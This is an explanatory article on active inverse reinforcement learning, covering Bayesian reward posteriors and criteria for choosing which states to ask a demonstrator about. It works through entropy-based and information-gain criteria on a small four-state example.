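# Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Using Uncertainty About the Reward to Choose What to Ask a Demonstrator

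## Learning a reward by choosing what to ask

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what someone wants from how they act. What they want is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action a person might take in each situation. It is inferred from demonstrations, which are records of the actions taken by a demonstrator, either a person or a simulated policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function that a designer has written down and searching for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem under that name in 1998, but control theorists had worked on essentially the same question, as inverse optimal control, since a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman.

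*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic among the uses of IRL. Most of that work estimates a single reward function. This estimate is uncertain because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, and because any set of demonstrations is limited. Bayesian IRL therefore keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. In active IRL, the learner also uses that distribution to choose which situation to ask the demonstrator about next.

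Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to ask a demonstrator rather than simply watch. Demonstrators' time is scarce, and recordings of everyday behaviour may contain few of the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave well. The paper also presents Bayesian IRL as one way to carry out Russell's proposal for beneficial AI, in which a machine starts out uncertain about human preferences and treats human behaviour as evidence about them.

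### Decisions, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a), and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and γ makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

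*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of 36 squares for experiments. Each square is a state, and the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put. Ordinary squares have a reward of −1. A goal square has a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Mud, water and lava squares have rewards between 0 and −100, which the learner does not know. One corner square is a "jail" with a negative reward, and an agent that enters it can never leave.

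A policy gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects from there on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. IRL relies most heavily on the optimal action value, Q(s, a; R), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, if R is the reward:

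Q(s, a; R) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b; R)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the next action b. With γ = 0.9, a step that has a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 100 has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. A demonstrator who dislikes mud a lot may still be sensible to wade through it, because the action value includes the reward for reaching the goal on the far side.

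### Many rewards for one behaviour

A computer can calculate an optimal policy from a reward function, but it can't recover a unique reward function from an observed policy, because a large set of reward functions makes that policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

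The ambiguity also arises in less trivial cases. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe a small MDP in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state s1. The preferred action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain this behaviour.

More data would resolve some of this ambiguity, but part of it would remain after any number of demonstrations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much remains for several kinds of data. The best-known source is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Along a run of behaviour, the discounted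 additions cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(starting state). That term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so all the action values in a state shift by the same amount and the behaviour doesn't change.

### From answers to a reward posterior

Ramachandran and Amir responded to the ambiguity by treating each observed action as evidence, in the statistical sense, about the reward. This requires a formula for how likely each action is if a given reward is the true one. They took the probability to rise exponentially with the optimal action value:

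P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R))

where the sum runs over all actions b in state s. A demonstrator who behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number β sets how reliably the better actions win: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. With two actions the formula depends only on d, the amount by which the first action's value exceeds the second's, and reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). If the first action is better by 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time.

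Bayes' rule then turns answers into beliefs. If P(R) is the probability that the learner gave to reward R at the outset (the prior), and the demonstrator has taken actions a₁, …, aₙ in states s₁, …, sₙ, then

P(R | answers) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Scaling the result to sum to one gives the reward posterior. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a whole run of behaviour is, but by the same factor under every reward, so they cancel. The learner still needs them to calculate the action values.

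An imperfect demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one about how much better one action is than another. Perfect behaviour shows only which action is best in each state. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes more often when actions are close in value, so the frequency of its mistakes indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues showed that the full set of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's action probabilities determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the reward's average over next states, whereas an optimal policy leaves a much wider range of rewards possible.

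### The query loop

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published the first active algorithm, and later methods keep its outline:

1. Compute the reward posterior from the prior and whatever demonstrations already exist. There may be none.
2. Score every possible query with a query criterion, a formula that estimates from the reward posterior how useful the answer would be.
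3. Put the query with the highest score to the demonstrator.
4. Add the answer to the data and recompute the reward posterior.
5. Return to step 2, or stop once the budget of queries has run out or the learner has reached the precision it needs.

In the simplest version, the learner names one state and the demonstrator answers with one action (an action query). The learner can also name a starting state and ask for a whole run of behaviour from there (a trajectory query). The methods differ most in step 2. The learner has to choose a query before it sees the answer, so a criterion can use only the reward posterior and the answers that the posterior makes likely.

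The loop needs several things before the first question, including the dynamics (the transition probabilities). The standard set-up gives the learner everything about the MDP except the reward.

Another is β, which enters the formula only as a multiplier on the action values, so a demonstrator with β = 2 and a given reward behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and twice the reward. β also determines how much one answer counts. Suppose one candidate reward makes action 1 better by 2 and another makes action 2 better by 2. At β = 1, a single choice of action 2 multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by about 7. At β = 3, it multiplies them by about 400. A learner that assumes too high a β will therefore treat an ordinary slip as nearly conclusive evidence.

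The prior must also cover the true reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the demonstrator does.

The last assumptions are that the demonstrator pursues one fixed reward, follows the same policy throughout, and does not experiment. Each answer is then independent of the others, given the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that real people seldom meet these assumptions exactly, and a later section covers inconsistent answers.

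### Two goals

Ramachandran and Amir separated two uses of IRL, and the choice between them affects which questions are worth asking.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. A biologist may want to know what motivates mice in a maze, or an engineer may want to know what drivers care about. Bajgar and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on PAC policies, measure success at this goal by the entropy of the final reward posterior. Entropy is a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it is zero when one candidate reward has all the probability.

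More often the aim is a policy that performs well on the demonstrated task, which is called apprenticeship learning. Performance is measured by regret, the value lost by following the learner's policy instead of the best policy for the true reward. The learner cannot compute its regret without knowing the true reward, but it can minimise the average regret over the reward posterior, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that this requires solving only one planning problem. For a fixed policy, the value in each state is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the dynamics. The policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the posterior mean reward, so the policy optimal for that mean reward has the lowest expected regret.

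A policy with low average regret can still have a small chance of very high regret. Where errors are serious, the learner may aim for a PAC ("probably approximately correct") policy, whose regret is below a tolerance ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

An example from the 2025 PAC paper shows how learning the reward differs from learning a good policy. In one state, action 1 has a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and action 2 has a reward of 1. Action 1 is better either way, so a learner that needs only a good policy has no reason to ask about this choice. A learner that must identify the reward still has one bit of uncertainty to remove, and removing it would be slow. If the choice is a single step and β = 1, the demonstrator picks action 2 in 1.8% of answers when action 1's reward is 5 and in about 0.25% when it is 7. Telling those rates apart takes on the order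 of a hundred answers.

The extra knowledge can be useful if the task changes. If someone later adds a third action worth 6, the best choice depends on whether action 1 is worth 5 or 7. Ramachandran and Amir gave this as a main reason to infer a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's actions directly, since a learner can use the reward to compute a new policy after the environment changes. If the task won't change, learning the full reward takes more questions than finding the best policy requires.

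### What further answers can settle

The learner is uncertain about the demonstrator's next answer for two reasons. It does not know the true reward, and even if it did, it could not be sure of the answer, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part and illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% but have little confidence in that estimate because she lacks data. More data would improve only the 20% estimate.

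The jail square is the extreme case in IRL. Every action there has the same result, so the demonstrator chooses each of the five with equal probability, whatever the reward is. The answer is as unpredictable as possible, but it carries no information about the reward. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood is one fifth for every candidate reward, so it cancels, and the posterior stays the same no matter how many times the learner asks about the jail.

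Uncertainty about the reward is not necessarily reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty fails unless it states which data the learner can obtain. In the paper's construction, a hidden bit determines the labels at one location, but all the training data come from another location, where the labels are coin flips. No amount of that training data reveals the bit, but a single label from the first location does.

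IRL has the same structure. Demonstrations in one fixed environment can never distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed, for a closely related model of the demonstrator, that observing behaviour under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the mass or friction of the objects that an operator handles. Whether the remaining uncertainty can be reduced therefore depends partly on which queries are available.

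How much uncertainty about the reward is worth reducing depends on the goal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse, and that a measure of uncertainty should follow from a decision and its loss. For example, if one option's reward could be 5 or 7 and the other's is 1, the uncertainty is real and reducible, but resolving it would not change the present policy.

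### A four-state example

To compare the query criteria, later sections use the same invented example, which is small enough to work by hand. It has four states, and in each the demonstrator chooses between action 1 and action 2. The episode ends after that one choice, so an action's value is its reward. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After the answers so far, three reward functions remain possible: A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1.

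For each candidate, the table lists the advantage d, which is the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2. The demonstrator answers "action 1" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

| State | Advantage of action 1 under A, B, C | Probability of answer "action 1" under A, B, C | Averaged over A, B, C | Mean advantage | Learner's present choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0, 0, 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | either |
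| Margin | +1, +3, +2 | 0.731, 0.953, 0.881 | 0.835 | +1.9 | action 1 |
| Split | +2, −2, +2 | 0.881, 0.119, 0.881 | 0.576 | +0.4 | action 1 |
| Hazard | +1, +1, −8 | 0.731, 0.731, 0.0003 | 0.658 | +0.1 | action 1 |

The averages weight each candidate by its probability. In Split, for example, A and C together have probability 0.6, so the learner expects the answer "action 1" with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576. The learner bases its present choices on the mean advantage, consistent with the result of Ramachandran and Amir. It would make the same choices if it took the action most likely to be best, since action 1 is best with probability 1 in Margin, 0.6 in Split and 0.9 in Hazard.

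Tie is like the jail, because the answers there are pure noise. Margin is like the choice between an action worth 5 or 7 and one worth 1, because the candidate rewards agree on which action is better and differ only on how much better it is. In Split, the learner has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong action, which would lose 2. In Hazard, action 1 is very probably right and would gain 1, but it loses 8 if C is the true reward.

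The states also differ in which candidates the demonstrator's answers can distinguish. A and C give identical answer probabilities in Split, so no number of questions there would tell them apart, and the same is true of A and B in Hazard. Margin is the only state where all three candidates give different probabilities. Enough questions there would identify the reward, and so determine what to do in Split and Hazard, even though the choice in Margin would never change.

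Each candidate fixes the advantages in all four states, so an answer about one state can change the learner's choice in another. Suppose the learner asks about Split and the demonstrator takes action 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.881, 0.119 and 0.881 and rescales them to about 0.76, 0.08 and 0.15. The learner's choice in Split stays the same. In Hazard, action 1 has the higher mean only while C's probability is below one ninth. That probability is now higher, so the learner switches to action 2 in Hazard, even though it asked only about Split.

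## Asking where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain

A learner that can choose its questions might start by asking about the states where it is least sure what the demonstrator would do. The reward posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions, so the learner has to derive a measure of uncertainty for each state from it. A learner can also be very unsure of the reward and still know what the demonstrator will do, as in Lopes and colleagues' example of a state with only one available action.

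Researchers have measured this uncertainty in two main ways. Binned policy entropy, the 2009 criterion, measures how much the demonstrator's action probabilities vary across the candidate rewards. Predicted-action entropy measures how hard the next action is to predict. The two measures can rank states very differently.

### Sorting action probabilities into bins

The 2009 method samples N reward functions from the reward posterior. For each one, the learner solves the MDP and computes the probability of every action in every state, so each action in each state has N probabilities. If these are close together, the learner has little uncertainty about how the demonstrator behaves in that state.

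Lopes and colleagues measure the spread of these probabilities by their entropy. Probabilities are continuous, and the continuous version of entropy is an awkward measure of uncertainty (it can be negative, for instance). They therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into K bins of equal width. If μ(k; s, a) is the share of sampled rewards that put the probability of action a in bin k, the score of state s is

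H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μ(k; s, a) log μ(k; s, a)

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner asks about the state with the highest score.

In the four-state example with K = 10, the demonstrator at Split chooses action 1 with probability 0.881 under rewards A and C, which falls in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Under B the probability is 0.119, in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2. The two bins hold shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For action 2 the two probabilities are swapped, so the entropy is the same and Split scores 0.97.

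The criterion excludes ambiguity that no question about actions can resolve. Rewards that produce the same action probabilities fall into the same bins, so the ambiguity among them adds nothing to the score. The score measures only uncertainty about the policy, which repeated questions in a state reduce.

### The 2009 experiments

The simplest test has 21 states on a line, at −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0, and the demonstrator can step left or right. The reward is a quadratic function of the position x, θ₁(x − θ₂)², and the learner has to find θ₁ and θ₂. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², which peaks at 0.15. The learner starts with the demonstrator's actions in the three states at each end, and they all point inward. The reward must therefore peak somewhere between −0.8 and 0.8.

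In the run that Lopes and colleagues show, the learner asked about the states 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. The best steps there are right, left, right and left, so each answer narrowed the interval that could contain the peak. After the fourth answer, the learner's policy was optimal. The method roughly performed bisection, which finds a point by repeatedly halving an interval. The sampled rewards are split most evenly between left and right near the middle of the remaining interval, because about half of their peaks lie on each side.

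Four is also the fewest questions any method could guarantee here, because the switch from stepping right to stepping left could lie in any of 16 gaps between neighbouring states, and distinguishing 16 cases takes at least four two-way answers (2⁴ = 16). The learner could rely on one answer per state because it assumed β = 500, which makes a wrong step very unlikely.

A second test, the puddle world, is a square in which the agent must reach a goal region and avoid a puddle. The learner had to infer the positions of both and the sizes of the reward and penalty. Its questions clustered around the goal and the puddle. Neither test included a comparison with random querying.

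Lopes and colleagues made that comparison on grids. In a 15×15 grid, the only unknown was which square was the goal. The learner asked about 10 states at a time. Averaged over 50 trials, it needed about a third as many answers from the demonstrator as random querying did to reach the same policy error.

Each square in a 10×10 grid had an unknown reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The learner asked about two states at a time, again over 50 trials. This time active querying had no apparent advantage, and the researchers concluded that the extra computation would outweigh any small gain.

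### Why independent rewards make active querying harder

Lopes and colleagues attribute the null result to the prior's lack of structure. If the only unknown is the position of one goal, a single answer constrains the policy in many other states. For example, a demonstrator who steps north is probably not heading for any square to the south. If every square has a separate reward, the rewards can combine to produce any policy. An answer about one square then reveals little about the rest, so the learner needs answers from most of the grid, whatever order it asks in. It can skip squares where the answer is already clear, but this saves few questions.

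The advantage of active querying therefore depends heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already suggested priors under which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, and Lopes and colleagues expected active querying to do well with such priors. In the 2011 slides *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes similarly concludes that the choice of reward parameters affects how useful active querying is, and that active querying seems to be no worse than random querying.

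The 10×10 test may have understated the benefit of active querying, so it does not show that active querying always fails when rewards are independent. Sampling the full posterior was too slow for large grids, so the learner searched for one well-fitting reward and sampled only near it. It had 40 samples to represent its uncertainty about 100 unknown numbers, and may have represented that uncertainty poorly.

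Even when rewards are independent, one answer is evidence about several squares, because the value of an action includes the rewards of the squares that come after it. In 2024 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave each square of a 7×7 grid an independent random reward, and a criterion based on information gain beat random querying. Some squares in that grid ended the episode, which may also have made certain questions more useful than others.

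### The entropy of the predicted action

Predicted-action entropy is simpler to compute. The learner averages the action probabilities over the reward posterior, which gives its best prediction of the next answer, and then takes the entropy of that prediction:

p(a | s) = average of P(a | s, R) over the reward posterior

H(s) = −Σ p(a | s) log p(a | s)

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) tested this criterion in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*. Their model of the demonstrator replaces the usual single global reward with a set of subgoals, each with its own simple reward, and the demonstrator may pursue different subgoals in different parts of the environment. The test used randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions, and the learner started from a single observed action.

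The learner chose which state to ask about either at random or by one of three criteria. The criteria selected the state where the predicted action had the highest entropy, where the most likely action had the lowest probability, or where the two most likely actions were closest in probability. Over 200 runs, the learner's policy improved faster under all three criteria than under random querying. When there are only two actions, all three criteria select the same state, the one where the prediction is nearest to 50–50.

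Both ways of measuring uncertainty have versions for whole trajectories. In his slides, Lopes treats the binned entropy of each state as if it were a reward, plans the route that collects the most of it, and asks for a trajectory along that route. Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park used the entropy of the predicted action instead, in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration* (2023). Their learner chooses only the starting state. As Bajgar and colleagues set out the formula in their 2025 paper, the score is the total entropy that the learner expects along the demonstrator's trajectory:

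score(s₀) = expected value of H(s₀) + H(s₁) + H(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the demonstrator visits after s₀.

### Stuck in the jail

The average in the first step mixes uncertainty about the reward with the demonstrator's randomness. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of one bit whether the better action differs between candidate rewards or every candidate reward makes the two actions equally likely.

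No starting square can score higher than the jail. All five actions are equally likely there, so each step adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the maximum entropy for five actions. Bajgar and colleagues capped these trajectories at 15 steps in their 2024 experiments, which gives the jail a score of about 35 bits.

The learner therefore asks for a trajectory that starts in the jail. That trajectory changes neither the reward posterior nor the scores, so the jail has the highest score again in every later round.

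This happened in the 6×6 grid, which Bajgar and colleagues ran with 10 random assignments of the rewards. The learner that followed the criterion of Kweon, Hwang and Park asked only for trajectories from the jail. In their 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues repeated the test with a more reliable demonstrator and 16 random instances. That learner again asked only for trajectories from the jail, while learners that used information gain found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances.

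The researchers put the jail in the grid to expose this flaw, and a designer could avoid this particular case. The learner is given the dynamics, so it can check in advance that all five actions lead to the same place and leave the square off its list of queries. Ties that depend on the unknown rewards are harder to exclude, because the learner can detect them only from the demonstrator's answers.

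Milder forms of the problem appeared in grids without a jail. On the 7×7 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that predicted-action entropy did better than random querying at first and then levelled off. On an 8×8 grid in the 2025 paper, it brought little improvement after about 50 queries, because the learner kept querying squares where several actions were about equally good. At the start, much of the entropy comes from ignorance about the reward, so the criterion works reasonably well, but as the learner finds out more, a growing share of what remains comes from the demonstrator's own randomness.

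This may also help explain the better results of Šošić and colleagues. Their simulated demonstrator took one particular optimal action 90% of the time in every state. Its choice was never evenly split between actions, so the learner had no state like the jail to get stuck on.

The 2024 experiments also included a criterion that selects the state with the most uncertain action values. On the 6×6 grid it beat random querying early on, but later fell behind because the learner kept asking about states where the uncertainty could not be reduced. On the 7×7 grid it had no advantage at any stage.

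Binned policy entropy correctly gives the jail a score of 0. Under every candidate reward, each action has a probability of exactly one fifth, so all the samples fall in one bin. The jail therefore doesn't support Bajgar and colleagues' claim that the 2009 criterion also has the problem of equally good actions, though they give it as an example.

The objection is stronger when the learner must discover a tie from the answers. Suppose two actions are equally good, so each has a true probability of 0.5. With K = 10, 0.5 is the edge between two bins. As answers accumulate, the sampled probabilities concentrate around 0.5, but about half of them can stay on each side, which keeps the score near one bit however narrow the spread becomes. An odd number of bins would put 0.5 in the middle of a bin, but a true probability on any bin edge would still cause the same problem.

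### Scores in the four-state example

The table gives both scores for the four-state example, in bits, with K = 10 for the binned version.

| State | Predicted probability of "action 1" | Predicted-action entropy | Probability of "action 1" under A, B, C | Binned policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.500 | **1.00** | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.835 | 0.65 | 0.731, 0.953, 0.881 | **1.36** |
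| Split | 0.576 | 0.98 | 0.881, 0.119, 0.881 | 0.97 |
| Hazard | 0.658 | 0.93 | 0.731, 0.731, 0.0003 | 0.47 |

Under predicted-action entropy, the learner asks about Tie. It learns nothing from the answer, so Tie's score stays at 1.00. No state can score higher with two actions, so the learner will keep asking about Tie, as it did with the jail.

Binned policy entropy ranks Margin first and Tie last. In Margin, action 1 is better under all three candidates, but its probabilities fall in three different bins. In Split, the better action depends on the candidate, but the probabilities of action 1 fall in only two bins. Entropy depends on how the candidates are divided among the bins, not how far apart the bins are, so the gap between 0.881 and 0.119 counts no more than the gap between 0.731 and 0.881.

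Asking about Margin makes some sense for a learner that wants to identify the reward, because it is the only state where the demonstrator's answers can tell all three candidates apart, but this would take many answers. The demonstrator takes action 1 in Margin with probability 0.835, and that answer raises the probability of reward B only from 0.40 to 0.46. A single answer about Split moves that probability to either 0.08 or 0.83. One answer about Margin also leaves the learner's choices unchanged in all four states, whichever action the demonstrator takes.

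The ranking also depends on the number of bins. With K = 2, the bins distinguish little more than which action is more likely. All three candidates then share a bin in Margin, so Margin scores 0, and Split comes first with 0.97. Finer bins separate smaller differences in action probabilities, including those that don't affect which action is best.

### A counterexample to the binned criterion

In their 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues argue that the 2009 criterion can waste questions on states where the best action is already known. Their example has two states and a demonstrator with β = 2. The first state offers the familiar choice between action 1, worth 5 or 7, and action 2, worth 1. In the second, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 or 2 with probability 0.1, so either action could be better. They report that the criterion scores the first state 1.0 and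 the second 0.860, so the learner would ask about the first, even though it already knows the best action there.

However, the binned criterion doesn't give the score of 1.0, which treats the two possible probabilities of action 1, 0.9997 and 0.99999, as different outcomes. With K = 10, the number of bins in the same paper's experiments, both lie in the top bin and the state scores 0. Separating them would take almost 3,000 bins. The uncertain state still scores 0.860, because its possible probabilities of 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881 lie in three different bins, so in this example the learner would correctly ask about the uncertain state.

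The objection applies again when the rewards are smaller. Suppose action 1 is better by either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. At β = 2 the demonstrator then chooses it with probability 0.731 or 0.881. These probabilities fall in different bins, so the state scores 1.0, and the learner asks about it before the uncertain state.

The weakness therefore appears when β times the advantage of the better action is small enough to keep the action probabilities away from 0 and 1. A nearly perfect demonstrator, like the one the learner assumed in the line world, takes each action with probability close to 0 or 1 in almost every state. The bins then mainly record which action is best, and binned policy entropy works much better as a guide to improving the policy.

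Asking where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain has done less well with a noisier demonstrator. On the 8×8 grid, where β was 2, Bajgar and colleagues found that two criteria based on information gain led to lower regret and less uncertainty about the reward than binned policy entropy did. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested active querying with a newer inference method, using one criterion based on information gain and one based on value-at-risk, but neither of the two entropy measures.

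## Asking for the most information about the reward

A learner that asks where the answer is hardest to predict can keep asking about situations where the demonstrator acts randomly, as in the jail. Choosing questions by their expected information gain about the reward avoids this problem. This gain is the average amount by which an answer will reduce the entropy of the reward posterior. Bajgar and colleagues call the criterion Reward-EIG in their 2025 paper. In 1956, long before IRL, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring experiments by their expected information.

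### Two forms of one score

Suppose the learner is considering a question about state s. Its present uncertainty about the reward is H(R) = −Σ P(R) log P(R), summed over the candidate rewards. If the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule gives a new posterior with entropy H(R | a). The learner can't know the answer in advance, so it weights each possible answer by its predicted probability p(a | s):

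EIG(s) = H(R) − Σₐ p(a | s) H(R | a)

The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, and an answer that picks one of two actions can give at most one bit of information.

This form takes a lot of computation because it needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. A 7×7 grid with five actions would need 49 × 5 = 245 posteriors before each question. Bajgar and colleagues report about 20 seconds per posterior in their 2024 experiments. At that rate, choosing each question would take more than 80 minutes.

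Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. It can be rearranged as

P(R | a) / P(R) = P(a | s, R) / p(a | s)

Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of a reward and an answer, weighting each pair by its probability. The left side becomes the expected fall in the entropy of the reward, which is the score above. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the answer:

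EIG(s) = H(a | s) − Σ P(R) H(a | s, R)

H(a | s) is the predicted-action entropy from the previous section. The sum is the average entropy the answer would still have if the learner knew the reward. This remaining entropy comes only from the demonstrator's random choice, so subtracting the sum removes the demonstrator's randomness from the score.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) built a general method on this rearrangement, which needs only the current posterior. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it favours questions on which the candidates make confident but conflicting predictions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) applied the same formula to reward learning, with a user who answers each query by choosing from a small set of reward functions.

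*Improving through Interaction* (2026) analyses the two terms for a robot that asks a person to rank its movements. The predicted-answer entropy is highest when the movements have equal reward under the robot's current estimate. The subtracted term is lowest when the movements are as different as possible. The best queries therefore compare very different movements that seem equally good so far.

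### Split and Tie by hand

In Split, the demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 0.881 under rewards A and C, and 0.119 under B. The average is 0.576, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 0.983 bits. If the learner knew the reward, one action would have probability 0.881 and the other 0.119, which gives an entropy of 0.527 bits. The information gain is 0.983 − 0.527 = 0.456 bits.

The other form gives the same result. The current probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.361 bits. If the answer is "action 1", they become 0.76, 0.08 and 0.15, with an entropy of 1.008 bits. If the answer is "action 2", they become 0.14, 0.83 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.764 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.576 × 1.008 + 0.424 × 0.764 = 0.905 bits, which is 0.456 bits less than the current entropy.

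In Tie, the predicted answer is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The answer is also 50–50 under each candidate reward, so the average entropy with a known reward is also 1 bit and the difference is 0. Either answer leaves the posterior at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| State | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy if the reward were known | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.983 | 0.527 | **0.46** |
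| Hazard | 0.927 | 0.756 | 0.17 |
| Margin | 0.647 | 0.583 | 0.06 |
| Tie | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Margin had the highest binned policy entropy, 1.36 bits, which equals all of the learner's uncertainty about the three rewards. An unlimited number of answers in Margin would give that much information, because they would eventually reveal the exact action probabilities there, but a single answer gives only 0.06 bits. In an experiment, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that BALD scores tracked short-run changes in uncertainty about a model's parameters more closely than long-run changes in uncertainty about its predictions. It argues that the short run matters more for choosing data, because active learners usually plan only a short way ahead.

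The score is an average, so a particular answer can leave the learner less certain than before. If the demonstrator takes action 2 in Hazard, the probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.29, and the entropy of the posterior rises from 1.36 to 1.57 bits. This answer is still useful, because the learner should now avoid action 1 in Hazard.

The learner also looks only one question ahead. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They cite proofs that choosing one question at a time can come close to the best possible result.

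### Estimating the score by simulation

When the answer is a single action, the learner can draw rewards from the posterior and sum exactly over the few possible actions. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of this calculation shrinks in proportion to the number of sampled rewards. When the answer is a trajectory, there are too many possibilities for an exact sum, since even ten steps with five actions each allow almost ten million action sequences.

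Bajgar and colleagues therefore describe a nested Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces both averages in the formula with averages over random samples. For each candidate starting state, the learner does the following:

1. It samples N reward functions from the posterior and computes the Boltzmann-rational policy for each.
2. It simulates M trajectories from the starting state under each of these policies.
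3. It computes how likely each trajectory is under the reward that generated it, by multiplying the probabilities of the actions along the way.
4. It computes the same likelihood under all N sampled rewards and takes the average.
5. It takes the logarithm of the likelihood from step 3 divided by the average from step 4, and averages the result over all the simulated trajectories.

In symbols, if τᵢⱼ is the j-th trajectory simulated under reward Rᵢ, the estimate is

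EIG(s₀) ≈ (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log p(τᵢⱼ | Rᵢ) − log( (1/N) Σₖ p(τᵢⱼ | Rₖ) ) ]

Step 3 leaves out the transition probabilities because they are the same under every reward and so cancel in the ratio in step 5, as they do in Bayes' rule.

The four-state example shows why one simulation is not enough. If the learner samples reward A and simulates the answer "action 1" in Split, the log ratio is log₂(0.881 / 0.576) = 0.61 bits. If the simulated demonstrator takes action 2 by mistake, the log ratio is log₂(0.119 / 0.424) = −1.83 bits. Individual results in Split range from −2.27 to 1.06 bits, and their mean is 0.46 bits.

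Nested estimates also have a systematic error, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, traces to the logarithm. Even if the average in step 4 is correct on average over repeated runs, its logarithm is not. With separate samples for the inner average, the estimate tends to be too high. It also converges more slowly than an ordinary average. Making the typical error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much simulation for a standard nested estimate, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

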